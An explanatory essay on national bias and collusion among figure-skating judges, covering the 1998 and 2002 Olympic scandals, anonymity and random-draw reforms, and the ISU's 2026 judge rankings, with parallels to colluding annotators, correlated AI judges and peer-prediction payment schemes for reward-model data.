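Zitzewitz suggested correcting biased opinions, which would treat the two kinds of outlier differently because it uses a judge's record as well as the latest score. If E has scored compatriots 1.2 points too high on average, an official can subtract 1.2 from E's score for the next compatriot and still count it. This needs a long record and some way to distinguish favouritism from taste. It also stops working if judges adapt, since a judge who expects to lose 1.2 points can add another 1.2. Zitzewitz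 told The Christian Science Monitor that a strong, disinterested chair could prevent this by listening less to everyone whose opinions had become too extreme.

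## Collusion among judges

Trimming stopped judge E from making Z win. But if D and E exaggerate together, the trimmed mean drops one of their scores and still counts the other.

Judges collude when they coordinate scores that differ from their real opinions in order to change a result. In vote trading, one judge might mark up another's compatriots in the pairs event, and the other might return the favour in the ice dance. Both can gain if each cares mainly about a different event.

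Judges can also agree for innocent reasons. D and E may share a taste for whatever Z does well, or may have learned the same idea of good skating from the same teachers. E may also see the marks of D, a respected colleague, and adjust their own marks toward them. Copying means E's score adds almost no independent information, but E isn't trying to change who wins.

Two judges can favour the same performers for the same bad reason without discussing it. UC Davis' *Politics Bias Olympic Figure Skating Scores* describes research on Olympic judges from NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, who tended to mark down skaters from the opposing alliance. Their behaviour changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Political loyalty alone could produce this pattern.

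### The 1998 and 2002 Olympics

Before the 1998 Winter Olympics in Nagano, the Canadian judge Jean Senft complained that she had heard judges agree on results in advance, and skating officials demanded proof. At the Games, she secretly taped a phone call from the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov. According to Time (2002), he asked her to vote for the Ukrainian skaters in exchange for his support for a Canadian ice dance couple. The ISU suspended Balkov for a year and Senft for six months.

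Penner (2002), in *Olympic Insider*, gives a fuller account. The ISU first reprimanded Senft for national bias. She appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport with recordings that suggested collusion among at least three judges, and the court overturned the reprimand. The ISU then suspended her and Balkov, who was judging Olympic ice dance again by 2002.

At those Games, in Salt Lake City, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia won the pairs event with first places from five of the nine judges. Many spectators thought Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada had skated better. The judges from Russia, Ukraine, China, Poland and France preferred the Russians, and those from the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan preferred the Canadians.

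The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said that Didier Gailhaguet, the head of the French skating federation, had pressured her to vote for the Russians. The referee reported this to the ISU, which suspended her within days, and the Canadians also received gold. She later retracted the statement, saying that she had voted her conscience and had spoken under emotional distress. Gailhaguet denied wrongdoing. In April 2002, the ISU banned both for three years. It found that Le Gougne had voted on Gailhaguet's orders and had failed to report him (Deseret News, *French judge chief suspended*, 2002).

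The alleged trade was that a Russian judge would support the French couple in the ice dance in return. Fox News (2015) traces one version of this claim to an unnamed skating official quoted in USA Today. The findings against Le Gougne and Gailhaguet describe strategic scoring under orders but no trade. Such scoring would be collusion between judges only if another judge was part of the arrangement. *Skating Scandal at 2002 Winter Olympics* (Maclean's, 2002) pointed out that a conspiracy would have needed someone on the other side.

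The ISU heard 13 witnesses but did not call the other four judges who had voted for the Russians, according to lawyers for Le Gougne and Gailhaguet. Those four may simply have preferred the Russians' skating. The Christian Science Monitor's *The cultural vagaries behind ice-judging 'madness'* suggested at the time that Russians and East Europeans might value a balletic style even with small mistakes, while many Westerners cared more about flair and flawless jumps.

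### Why five judges were enough

Skating then used majority of ranks, under which skaters won if five of the nine judges ranked them first, however slight each judge's preference. Suppose five judges put the Russians ahead by 0.1 points and four put the Canadians ahead by 0.3. The Russians win on ranks, although the Canadians lead by about 0.08 points on average. For the Russians to win on average score, the five judges would each have to put them ahead by more than 0.24 points, which would be easier to notice.

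A scheme can also work with only one dishonest judge. If four of the nine already prefer the Russians, one traded vote decides the event. Time reports that many people expected the other eight judges to split four to four, leaving Le Gougne with the deciding vote.

### Two judges exaggerate together

On the invented panel, suppose D and E both report 10 for Z and 5.0 for Y, and all the other scores stay honest:

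| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.58 | 6.22 | 7.32 | Z |
| Trimmed mean | 6.57 | 6.17 | 7.37 | Z |
| Median | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | X |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | X |

The plan works under the mean and the trimmed mean but backfires under the median. Y would have won with honest scores, but D and E have pushed it below X, the performance they like least. No scores from D and E could have made Z win, because they can't lower X's median below 6.5 or raise Z's above 6.1.

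If they persuade C to join them, the median offers no protection, because three of five judges who report the same score determine it, whatever A and B report.

Each rule for combining scores fails when enough judges collude. If the scale had no upper limit, one judge could raise the mean as far as they liked, and two could do the same to a trimmed mean that drops one score from each end. On a panel of nine, it would take five judges to raise the median without limit.

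A high threshold can also give judges a reason to collude, because a judge who gains nothing by exaggerating alone may gain a great deal by completing a majority. Zitzewitz (2012) notes in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that majority of ranks guards strongly against manipulation by a minority but may encourage manipulation by a majority.

### Signs of vote trading in ordinary results

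The standard test for favouring compatriots misses colleagues who join in, because it treats an increase shared by the whole panel as quality. Zitzewitz instead compared the scores that the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel:

score = skater + round + b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + error

The skater term represents the skater's usual level, and the round term accounts for generous or harsh scoring in a particular round. The coefficient b is the total advantage of having a compatriot judge, including any help from the other judges.

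In results from before the 2002 scandal, only 25–30% of this advantage came from the compatriot judge, and 70–75% came from the other judges. Each of the others helped much less than the compatriot, but there were more of them. Suppose a compatriot adds 0.3 points and the other eight judges add 0.1 each. The skater's average rises by 0.12 points. The standard test would find a bonus of only 0.2 for the compatriot judge, which would raise the average by just 0.02.

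Differences in taste don't easily explain why the same foreign judge would score the same skater higher when a compatriot of the skater is on the panel. Copying might explain it, if judges defer to a colleague who knows the skater or don't want their own marks to stand out. Zitzewitz's other evidence is harder to explain by copying. In results from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the judges' part of the score by 0.390 points, and a compatriot judging another discipline at the same event raised it by 0.094. The judge in the other discipline gave no marks that the skater's panel could copy, but could return a favour from the panel's judges.

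Better skating doesn't seem to explain the advantage. The judges did not control the difficulty values of skaters' programmes or the deductions for obvious faults such as falls, and neither showed a compatriot effect.

By this time, the ISU had stopped publishing which judge gave which score, so Zitzewitz could no longer measure each judge's bonus. A lone biased judge should produce one unusually high mark. When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the gap between the highest and the median total grew by 0.22 points from an average of 6.41. But the spread of the middle half of the marks grew by a similar proportion, 0.14 points from 4.56, which suggests that more than one judge was changing their marks.

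Zitzewitz also looked for voting blocs in the earlier results, leaving out the 2002 Olympic pairs event. The best-fitting division put France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in one bloc and Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in another. The judges in the 2002 event split similarly, except that China, which voted with Russia there, belonged to neither bloc. The blocs could reflect shared taste rather than collusion. Zitzewitz concedes that the analysis also can't show whether a compatriot judge creates an unfair advantage or cancels an unfair disadvantage.

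In Zitzewitz's ski jumping data, by contrast, the other judges gave slightly lower marks, which cancelled the bonus a jumper got from a compatriot judge. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) found no such effect in seven later seasons. The judges may have changed their behaviour, or the small effect in the earlier data may have been chance. Either way, a sport can't rely on honest judges to cancel a colleague's bias.

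### Looking for collusion in the scores

In the Olympic cases, a tape and Le Gougne's own statement exposed the suspected deals. Hand signals exposed two other judges at the 1999 World Championships, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Collusion is much harder to detect when the scores are the only evidence.

An analyst can start with residuals, the parts of the scores left over after subtracting estimates of quality and severity. If two judges' residuals rise and fall together over many performances, something other than quality connects them. Independent judges' residuals should be slightly negatively correlated, because subtracting the panel's average forces the residuals for each performance to add up to zero. On a panel of five, the expected correlation is −0.25.

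When the judges on the invented panel score honestly, the correlation between D's and E's residuals is above 0.99. The correlations among A, B and C are just as high. The test therefore finds two groups but can't show which one colluded, or whether either did.

An analyst looking for collusion also has to account for shared taste. Suppose two judges' residuals have a correlation of 0.6, which falls to 0.1 once the model includes how much each judge likes ornate choreography. Shared taste then explains most of their agreement. But a model flexible enough to fit any stable preference may also fit one judge's preference for the other's compatriots, and so treat collusion as taste. A safer approach is to estimate taste from performances in which neither judge has a favourite, then check whether the same preferences predict their scores when a favourite competes.

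The explanations also make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change:

| Explanation | Unconnected performer with the same style | Judges cannot see each other's marks | One of the two leaves the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste or training | Both still approve | Agreement remains | The other's scores stay the same |
| Copying | Depends on the judge being copied | Agreement falls | The copier's scores change |
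| Collusion | The extra support disappears | Agreement can remain | The other may stop helping |

If judges D and E mark up each other's compatriots, that is further evidence of collusion, but judges from countries with similar skating styles may honestly like each other's skaters. It would be more suspicious if D marked up E's compatriots only at competitions where E was judging D's.

Testing many pairs of judges will also produce false alarms. The 55 judges in the freeski data of Krumer and colleagues could form 1,485 pairs. If every pair had judged together often enough to be tested, a test that flags one innocent pair in a hundred would flag about 15 pairs even if nobody colluded. Shared taste would cause more false alarms. A flagged pair is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to punish anyone.

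Colluding judges can also make honest judges look biased. In a recent ISU case, a complaint alleged that judges from four countries worked together on ice dance results. They allegedly marked couples who deserved the top three places slightly too low and their own couples slightly too high. Honest judges' marks for the best couples then seemed inflated by comparison, which drew officials' attention to the honest judges instead. *Judge Yuri Balkov (UKR) banned* (gsk8, 2025), a skating forum post, quotes this part of the complaint.

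In March 2025, the ISU's disciplinary commission banned Balkov, the judge from the 1998 tape, from the sport for life. According to 112.ua (2025), Balkov denied any connection to manipulation, and the commission dismissed the complaint against three other people for lack of evidence. The decision therefore does not establish that the alleged four-country group existed.

### Drawing judges by lot

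Once the ISU began to drop some judges' scores at random after the 2002 scandal, judges planning a deal could no longer be sure that their scores would count. Suppose a computer picks nine of twelve judges, and whichever pair most of the nine prefer wins:

| Colluding judges among the twelve | Chance that at least five are picked |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 100% |

Colluders now need eight judges to be certain of winning, compared with five on an ordinary panel of nine. But most of this improvement comes from having more judges. If all twelve scores counted, a majority would take seven judges, and five colluders with no other support would always lose, whereas the draw gives them a 16% chance of winning.

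Random selection also discards honest judges' scores. The statistician John Emerson tested all 220 ways of picking nine of the twelve judges for the women's short programme at the 2006 European Championships. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* reports that only 50 gave the same ranking as the official result. The winner did not depend on the draw, but the next four skaters were within 0.84 points of one another, and their order depended heavily on it. At that year's World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs event would have changed places if all the judges' scores had counted, according to Zitzewitz.

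Choosing judges by lottery before the event avoids discarding any scores. At the 2014 Olympics, officials drew nine judges from a pool of 13 for each part of the women's event. This makes deals riskier, because a judge may promise a vote and then not be picked. But it can't remove a dishonest judge from the pool, and Athletic Business' *Another Olympics, Another Figure Skating Controversy* reports that Balkov was one of the judges drawn for the women's free skate.

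### Coordinated annotators

A developer who collects judgments for a reward model can limit collusion by assigning outputs to annotators at random. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators collude and three annotators judge each pair of outputs. The colluders will be a majority on only about 3 pairs in 10,000. If annotators choose their own tasks, the same ten people can all choose the outputs they care about.

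Random assignment protects individual verdicts better than it protects the reward model. Suppose one-fifth of annotators have agreed always to prefer answers that praise a certain company, and everyone else is evenly split. Those answers then win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry gives them a reward about 0.4 higher. A coalition of any size has some effect, and one with 2% of annotators would still raise the reward by about 0.04.

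Taking a majority vote first can make the problem worse. If three randomly assigned annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, praising answers win 65% of the pairs, and their extra reward grows from 0.4 to 0.6. The coalition gains because the other annotators don't consistently prefer the opposing answer. Majority voting weakens a coalition only when most other annotators agree on a different choice.

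One person may also control several accounts. Random error can help expose this, because two people with identical tastes still make separate mistakes. Suppose each of two accounts scores the same outputs twice, and the correlations between its first and second scores are r₁ and r₂. If the accounts' random errors are independent, the correlation between their scores should not exceed

√(r₁ × r₂)

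except by chance. If both accounts have a repeat correlation of 0.7, the limit is also 0.7. A correlation of 0.95 between them would mean that they share errors as well as taste. One account may be copying the other, or the same person or program may be submitting the same answers twice. But someone who answers afresh on each account will make new mistakes each time and pass this test. Login or payment records might still connect the accounts.

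### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges can act like a coalition without colluding. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may overrate the same outputs. If five of nine AI judges are closely related models that always give the same score, they determine every median, just as five colluding judges on a nine-member skating panel could decide a gold medal.

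AI judges from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. Sunkavalli's judges came from different developers, yet on some sets of essays they were all harsher on the strong essays. Subtracting each judge's average severity doesn't remove a shared tendency like this, so someone checking for correlated residuals could easily mistake it for coordination.

A developer can estimate how correlated AI judges' errors are by comparing their scores with human scores. But if the same human score serves as the reference for two AI judges, its random error becomes part of both judges' apparent errors and makes them look correlated. Suppose the AI judges' actual errors are independent with a variance of 1, and the human score has random error with a variance of 0.5. The apparent correlation is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33, even though the true correlation is zero. Comparing each AI judge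 with a different person's score avoids this, as long as the two people's errors are independent. Where quality is a matter of taste, the "errors" may include legitimate differences between the human and AI judges.

The more correlated the judges' errors are, the less precision a larger panel adds. If nine equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of 0.6, their average is about as precise as that of one and a half independent judges. A developer can first average the scores within each family of related models and then count each family once, so that a family doesn't gain influence by having more models on the panel.

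A less accurate judge can be the better addition if its errors are less correlated with those of the other judges. Suppose two related AI judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an error variance of 0.9. Replacing one of them with a judge whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the remaining judge's, reduces the error variance of the average to about 0.63.

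## Anonymity, publication and how judges are chosen and paid

Judges who trade votes need a way to check that the other side kept its promise. If the results sheet shows who gave which mark, a judge who agreed to support a foreign pair can't back out unnoticed. Without names, the judge can make the promise, mark honestly and blame the rest of the panel.

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU used this argument when it stopped publishing which judge gave which score. It also hoped that anonymity would protect judges from pressure at home. Similarly, economists know that public prices make it easier for cartel members to catch a firm that breaks an agreement to keep prices high.

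Opponents replied that outsiders need judges' names to find bias, since the standard test for whether judges favour compatriots requires knowing which judge gave each mark. The US skating federation opposed the change for this reason and kept publishing names at its national competitions. Zitzewitz points out that we can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

### Testing the 2002 reform

Zitzewitz compared three sets of competitions:

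| | Named judges, old scoring | Anonymous judges, old scoring | Anonymous judges, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 2000/01–2001/02 | 2002/03–2003/04 | 2003/04–2008/09 |
| Events | 16 | 23 | 107 |
| Performances | 2,976 | 3,678 | 15,159 |
| Average number of judges | 8.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Skaters with a compatriot on the panel | 53% | 69% | 68% |

The middle group is the most informative, because judges still used the old scale from 0 to 6.

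Zitzewitz could still measure the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel when judges were anonymous, because this requires only the panel's average scores and a list of the judges' countries. At major championships the ISU listed judges as representing the ISU instead of a country, so Zitzewitz identified their nationalities mostly from other events. Some of the measured advantage could come from skaters performing better at home, where compatriot judges are more common, but allowing for this reduced the estimates by only about 10%.

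After the ISU hid the names, the advantage rose by about 20%. The rise was not statistically significant, but if judges had behaved as before, the larger panels would have reduced the advantage by about 5%. Suppose a compatriot judge adds 3 units to a skater's score and each other judge adds 1, roughly the ratio before the reform. The average then rises by (3 + 7) / 8 = 1.25 units with eight judges and by (3 + 10) / 11 = 1.18 with eleven.

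Under the new scoring system, judges controlled less of the result, because difficulty values and fixed deductions accounted for about half the variation in total scores. But the advantage from favouritism was slightly larger relative to the differences between skaters than before the scandal, so it mattered at least as much to the results. It would have been harder to notice, because judges disagreed more about each performance and the advantage was slightly smaller relative to that disagreement.

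The comparison can't separate favouritism by the compatriot judge from help by the other judges. Anonymity may have reduced vote trading, as the ISU intended, while encouraging individual judges to favour compatriots more. The spread of marks gave no sign of a large shift from vote trading to individual favouritism, but this evidence is indirect. The ISU also introduced the random draw and larger panels in the same season as anonymity, and the scandal itself may have changed how judges behaved. The study therefore provides no evidence that the reform worked, but it doesn't establish that anonymity made things worse. Mercier and Heiniger cite it as showing that national bias and vote trading increased, but the rise it found was not statistically significant and doesn't support that claim.

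The ISU had promised to monitor judges itself. Zitzewitz argues that a single internal monitor may have interests of its own, whereas anyone can analyse published scores and check other people's analyses. The ISU made outside analysis even harder by removing names from some results it had already published and, in 2010, by starting to shuffle the order of the judges' scores. Zitzewitz recommends publishing named scores as a ready-made dataset. The dataset would hardly help colluding judges, who need to look up only a few marks, but it would save outside analysts from having to extract thousands of scores from web pages.

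### Named scores return

In 2016, the national federations voted almost unanimously to end anonymous judging, and the ISU began naming judges again from the 2016/17 season. Sonia Bianchetti, a former judge who had chaired a technical committee, told BuzzFeed News that anonymity was "the worst mistake ever made by the ISU". With the names public, its reporters could soon identify the 27 judges who most consistently favoured skaters from their own countries, which would have been impossible two years earlier.

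Judges still gave compatriots a bonus at the 2026 Olympics, even though biased judges had been identified. In 2018, BuzzFeed News found no major punishment for national bias in the previous decade of the ISU's online disciplinary records. The ISU kept its milder warnings private and stopped publishing their number after the 2014/15 season. Publishing each judge's marks also informs the national federations, which can replace a judge who marked their skaters too low.

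Freeski halfpipe judges also gave compatriots a measurable bonus before officials began to drop the highest and lowest marks, even though names and marks were public throughout the period that Krumer and colleagues studied.

*Transparency and Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner, 2022) examined a different kind of transparency, comparing ski jumping competitions that had spectators with those held without them during the pandemic. The data covered 126 competitions over five years, according to LMU's *Lack of transparency influences ski jumping competition* (2022). Judges favoured compatriots in both settings, but more so without spectators.

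This suggests that an audience can restrain judges, but the pandemic may also have changed who travelled, who competed and who judged. The study doesn't test whether publishing names helps. Spectators can boo a mark within seconds, whereas a published dataset matters only if someone analyses it and the sport acts on the result.

### Who appoints the judges

Zitzewitz's earlier research found that skating's national federations tended to select the judges who had favoured compatriots most in the past. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and tended to pick the least biased. The two systems could produce very different panels even if no judge changed how they scored. Suppose a country has five judges who give compatriots bonuses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A federation that wants medals would send the judge who gives 4 points, while a central body that wants fair results would send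 the one who gives 0.

After 2002, skating officials discussed letting the ISU choose the judges, but apparently did not adopt the idea. Event organisers still chose which countries would supply judges, and those countries' federations chose the people. Tim Gerber, a former US skater, told BuzzFeed News that if judges displease their federation, "their country will just remove them".

The judges at the 2018 Olympics fit this account. BuzzFeed News had flagged about one in eight judges overall (27 of more than 200), but one in three of those at the Olympics (16 of 48). Part of the difference may come from the test. Strong skating countries send more judges to the Olympics, and those judges score compatriots more often, which makes a consistent bonus easier to detect.

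The ISU now plans to use judges' records when it appoints them. By February 2026, it had analysed more than 750,000 marks for jumps, spins and other elements, and almost 270,000 marks for broader qualities of the programmes, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026). The ISU's director general, Colin Smith, said the aim was to identify the best officials and help the weaker ones improve.

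In June, the ISU announced a ranking system developed with a company called Maelstrom. It covers more than 500 judges at 84 competitions over three seasons, and assesses their accuracy, consistency and fairness (Slater, 2026, *ISU Congress 2026*). The ISU will first use the rankings to appoint judges for the 2027 World Championships, and later for other major events. In July, the ISU appointed Emilie Billow, a former member of its technical committee for singles and pairs, as its first head of officials for figure skating (ISU, 2026). Her role covers training and evaluating judges and appointing them to ISU events.

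If this works as planned, judges who want prestigious appointments will have less reason to please a national federation and more reason to do well in the rankings, so their behaviour will depend on the criteria used to rank them.

### When agreement becomes the goal

If judges are ranked on accuracy, and accuracy means closeness to the panel, they can improve their ranking by guessing their colleagues' scores. Lee (2008), in *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, found signs of this at the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003, where judges adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the others. In an earlier version of the study, Lee reported that the spread of scores also depended on how officials assessed the judges. Lee concludes that agreement may be a poor measure of whether an evaluation system works.

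When judges move their marks toward the score they expect others to give, a panel can look more accurate while its verdicts get worse. Suppose a skater's reputation leads everyone to expect a 7.0, but three judges privately think the performance deserves 7.6, 8.0 and 8.4. If each reports a mark halfway between their own opinion and 7.0, the marks are 7.3, 7.5 and 7.7. The gap between the highest and lowest marks has halved, so the judges seem more accurate, but the average has fallen from 8.0 to 7.5. If the skater's reputation had led everyone to expect an 8.0, the same performance would still have averaged 8.0.

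Hiding the marks until every judge has submitted prevents direct copying, but judges can still learn what panels tend to reward. Judges in performance sports typically see the panel's average after submitting their own score, according to Cheng and Gonzalez's *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*.

Defenders of such rankings can reply that a long record distinguishes habitual carelessness from an occasional unpopular opinion. Also, a judge who gives everyone unusual marks but treats compatriots and foreigners alike shows no national bias. A ranking therefore rewards conformity less when it gives more weight to fairness relative to accuracy.

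The ISU also seems to have anticipated the objection. In *ISU Congress 2026*, a forum summary of Maelstrom's presentation, cocteautwin (2026) wrote that the system would incorporate expert feedback because the outlier is sometimes right. According to the same summary, about 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed significant bias towards compatriots. Expert review could protect a judge who alone noticed a fault, since the reviewers can watch the video and consult the rule book. It offers less protection to a judge with unusual taste, because the reviewers would only be adding their own taste.

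### Selecting annotators

Many annotation projects use agreement in the same way, excluding annotators who often disagree with the majority or paying a bonus for matching it. On the invented panel, A, B and C match the majority in all three comparisons, while D and E match it in none. A developer who filters by agreement would remove D and E, raising the share of judges who prefer X to Z from 60% to 100%. The remaining data would look reliable, but only because the developer had removed the judges with the other taste.

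Paying judges for agreement can do more lasting damage than filtering out those who disagree. If the developer only filters out D and E, their honest answers may still exist in the original file. But if D and E learn to answer as A would, the file will show all five judges with the same taste, and no reward model could recover the difference, however carefully it represented each judge.

Developers also hide test questions among the real ones and exclude annotators who get them wrong. This works when a question has a right answer. If developers instead ask annotators to choose between a plain poem and an ornate one, and count the plain one as correct because most people chose it, the test selects people who like plain poems. Adding more such questions would only make the selection stricter.

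A developer can still test whether annotators are paying attention, for example by asking who dies in the story or by asking them to compare a poem with a copy whose lines have been shuffled. Repeating an earlier comparison tests consistency, though someone who always picks the longer text would pass. These checks should rest on facts about the text or on the annotator's earlier answers, so that a careful reader with unusual taste can pass.

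A developer needs a persistent identifier for each judge, a code such as "judge 17" that stays with the same person across tasks, to estimate severity, compare repeated answers or notice that two accounts always agree. The code doesn't have to reveal the person's name to the public. Anonymity is easier to protect in annotation than in skating, because publishing the nationalities needed to test for favouritism would identify almost nobody among thousands of annotators. On a skating panel it would reveal who the judges are, since each usually comes from a different country.

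### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

Economists have looked for payment schemes that give people a reason to answer honestly even when nobody can check the answers. Suppose half of all poems appeal to 90% of judges, the other half appeal to 60%, and everybody knows this. Each judge reads a poem and reports "like" or "dislike".

A judge who dislikes a poem should infer that it has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of being in the less popular half. The judge should then expect another judge to like it with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%. If the developer pays for agreement, this judge can expect to earn more by falsely reporting "like".

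Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes the reason to lie. The developer converts each judge's report into a forecast of the probability that another judge will report "like". A report of "dislike" becomes a forecast of 66%, and a report of "like" becomes a forecast of 78%. The developer then pays the judge according to the accuracy of the forecast, using the Brier rule, 1 − (forecast − outcome)². The judge who disliked the poem expects 0.776 for an honest report and 0.761 for a false one. The difference is small, but the developer can increase it by multiplying all the payments.

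To set the forecasts, the developer has to know how popular poems are and how opinions vary. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each judge two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the judges will give each answer? An answer then earns

ln( actual share / average predicted share )

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. Judges therefore earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. They also receive a second score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict honestly.

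In the example, judges who like a poem predict that 78% will like it, and those who dislike it predict 66%. If the poem is one of the less popular half, 40% dislike it, while the average prediction for "dislike" is only 26%. That answer earns ln(0.40 / 0.26), or about 0.42. With a large panel of otherwise honest judges, the scores are:

| | Reports "like" | Reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Poem that 60% like | −0.20 | 0.42 |
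| Poem that 90% like | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Average expected by a judge who likes the poem | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| Average expected by a judge who dislikes it | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Both kinds of judge expect to do best by being honest, even though most people like every poem.

The method depends on judges treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If everyone already knows that exactly 60% of judges prefer plain poems, every judge predicts 60% and both answers earn ln(1) = 0. Judges with the minority taste then have no incentive either to lie or to be honest. This is still better than paying for agreement, which would reward them for lying.

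A more serious weakness of both methods is that judges can coordinate on an answer that carries no information. If everyone reports "like" for every poem without reading it, peer prediction pays each judge 0.95, compared with an average of 0.82 when everyone is honest. Under the truth serum, they also predict that 100% will report "like", and each scores 0. An honest panel also averages 0 if the two scores have equal weight, so coordinating earns no more but saves the work of reading. A lone judge who still honestly predicts 66% loses 0.42 points on that prediction.

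Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a partial remedy in 2013. In a simple version, the developer pays judges when they agree on the same poem and deducts the same amount when their answers about different poems agree. Judges who always report "like" then earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest judges agree 67% of the time on the same poem and 62.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.045 on average.

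But judges can still coordinate on an obvious feature of the poems. Suppose half the poems are long, and every judge reports "like" for the long ones and "dislike" for the short ones. They always agree about the same poem and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.5, about eleven times as much as honest readers. AI judges that all prefer long poems could produce this pattern without colluding. Matching the poems for length would remove that cue, but not others, such as whether a poem rhymes.

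## Scoring by separate criteria

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU also replaced its scoring system. Each judge had given a performance two marks out of 6, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression, and only the order of the totals counted. Under the new points system, judges answer many narrower questions. Some developers have since similarly divided writing quality into separate criteria.

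### How a skating score adds up

ISU's *Sports Rules* and Zitzewitz describe these steps:

1. The skater submits a list of planned elements, such as jumps and spins.
2. A technical panel of three officials from different countries identifies what the skater actually did, with the help of slow-motion replay. If they disagree, the majority decides.
3. Each element has a base value in a table that the ISU publishes every year. A group that includes experienced skaters and coaches sets the values.
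4. Up to nine judges give each element a grade of execution from −5 to +5. Officials drop the highest and lowest grades, average the rest, convert the average into points and add it to the base value.
5. The judges also mark the whole programme out of 10 on three components. Composition is how the programme is put together, presentation is how expressively and musically the skater performs it, and skating skills are control, speed and flow. Officials again use trimmed means, then multiply them by a factor that roughly balances the components against the elements.
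6. Officials subtract points for faults such as falls.

In the 2017/18 season, when grades still ran from −3 to +3, a triple Lutz (a jump with three turns in the air) had a base value of 6.0 and each grade was worth 0.7 points, according to ISU's *Communication No. 2089*. Suppose nine judges gave the grades 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Without the 0 and the 3, the average is 1.57, which is worth 1.1 points, so the jump scores 7.1. If one judge who gave a 1 gave a 3 instead, the score would be 7.3.

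The table of base values and the technical panel affect the score far more here than any one judge does. A quadruple Lutz had a base value of 13.6, while a triple Lutz would have scored only 8.1 even if every judge had given it the top grade.

### What happened to favouritism and agreement

The ISU wanted to reduce judges' discretion and make it harder for a group of them to fix a result. The judges' own marks now counted for less of the total, but the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel did not fall.

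Separate marks let Zitzewitz see where the advantage arose. It was larger in the more subjective marks, as would be expected from either favouritism or national taste. But it was nearly as large in the grades of execution, which depend on technical matters such as whether the skater took off from the correct edge of the blade. Zitzewitz considers this hard to explain by taste. Having a compatriot lead the technical panel made no detectable difference to any part of the score.

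The new questions did not make judges agree more, either. Under the old system, skaters in the same round differed about three times as much as judges differed over a single performance. Under the new system, the ratio was only about 1.5 for individual components and 1.8 for the five components added together. Anonymity doesn't explain the drop, because anonymous judges using the old scale were about as consistent as named ones. One possible reason is that judges had to rank the skaters under the old system, but are now told to mark each performance without comparing it with the others.

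### Do the components measure different things?

At that time there were five components: skating skills, transitions, performance, choreography and interpretation. Zitzewitz reports how much skaters in the same round differed on each. The standard deviation of the sum of the five marks would have been about 2.2 if the marks had been uncorrelated and 4.85 if they had been perfectly correlated. It was actually 4.73, which implies an average correlation of about 0.94 between components.

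Either halo or skill could produce such a high correlation. Differences between judges of the same performance are more informative because the skating is identical. The same calculation on these differences gives an average correlation of roughly 0.5, so a judge who scored above the panel on one component tended to do so on the others. That figure still combines halo with general leniency and liking for a particular skater.

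The 2014 *Program Components Overview* lists five components, which the ISU has since cut to three. The three still overlap, since judges consider the music under both composition and presentation. In pairs and ice dance, they also consider how well the partners move together under both presentation and skating skills.

According to Slater's *ISU tightens GOE rules and refines judging criteria*, the ISU instructed judges in guidance dated May 2026 to separate the three marks more clearly. Judges should no longer let a powerful performance raise every mark, and should expect the marks to vary more. The risk is that judges will spread out their marks simply because officials expect it. To check, an analyst could subtract each judge's skating skills mark from their composition mark for each skater. If judges agree about which skaters have the largest differences, the two marks measure different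 things. If they don't, the extra variation is mostly noise, or taste that the judges do not share.

### Artistry on the balance beam

In *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*, Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues examined the forms on which five judges recorded artistry deductions for 194 beam routines at the 2011 World Championships. Judges could deduct up to 0.8 points in total for four separate faults: too little variation in rhythm, lack of sureness, weak artistry of presentation, and unsuitable gestures or facial expressions.

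The average deduction ranged from 0.18 points for the most lenient judge to 0.39 for the harshest. Disagreement about the order of routines matters more, because the same judges marked every gymnast. The average rank correlation between two judges was 0.60 for artistry and 0.73 for all other execution deductions. Ignoring ties, two judges therefore put a random pair of routines in the same order about 80% of the time for artistry and 87% for the rest. Part of the gap may come from artistry's coarser scale, which allowed only nine values.

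The separate criteria show differences that the totals hide:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducted for rhythm | 55% of routines | 75% |
| Deducted for sureness | 99% | 54% |

Judge 1 was much harsher about sureness but more lenient about rhythm, so a single severity for each judge would not describe Judge 1 well on either criterion. The judges almost never made deductions for gestures and facial expressions (three of the five made none, and the other two made ten between them), so this criterion adds almost nothing to the score.

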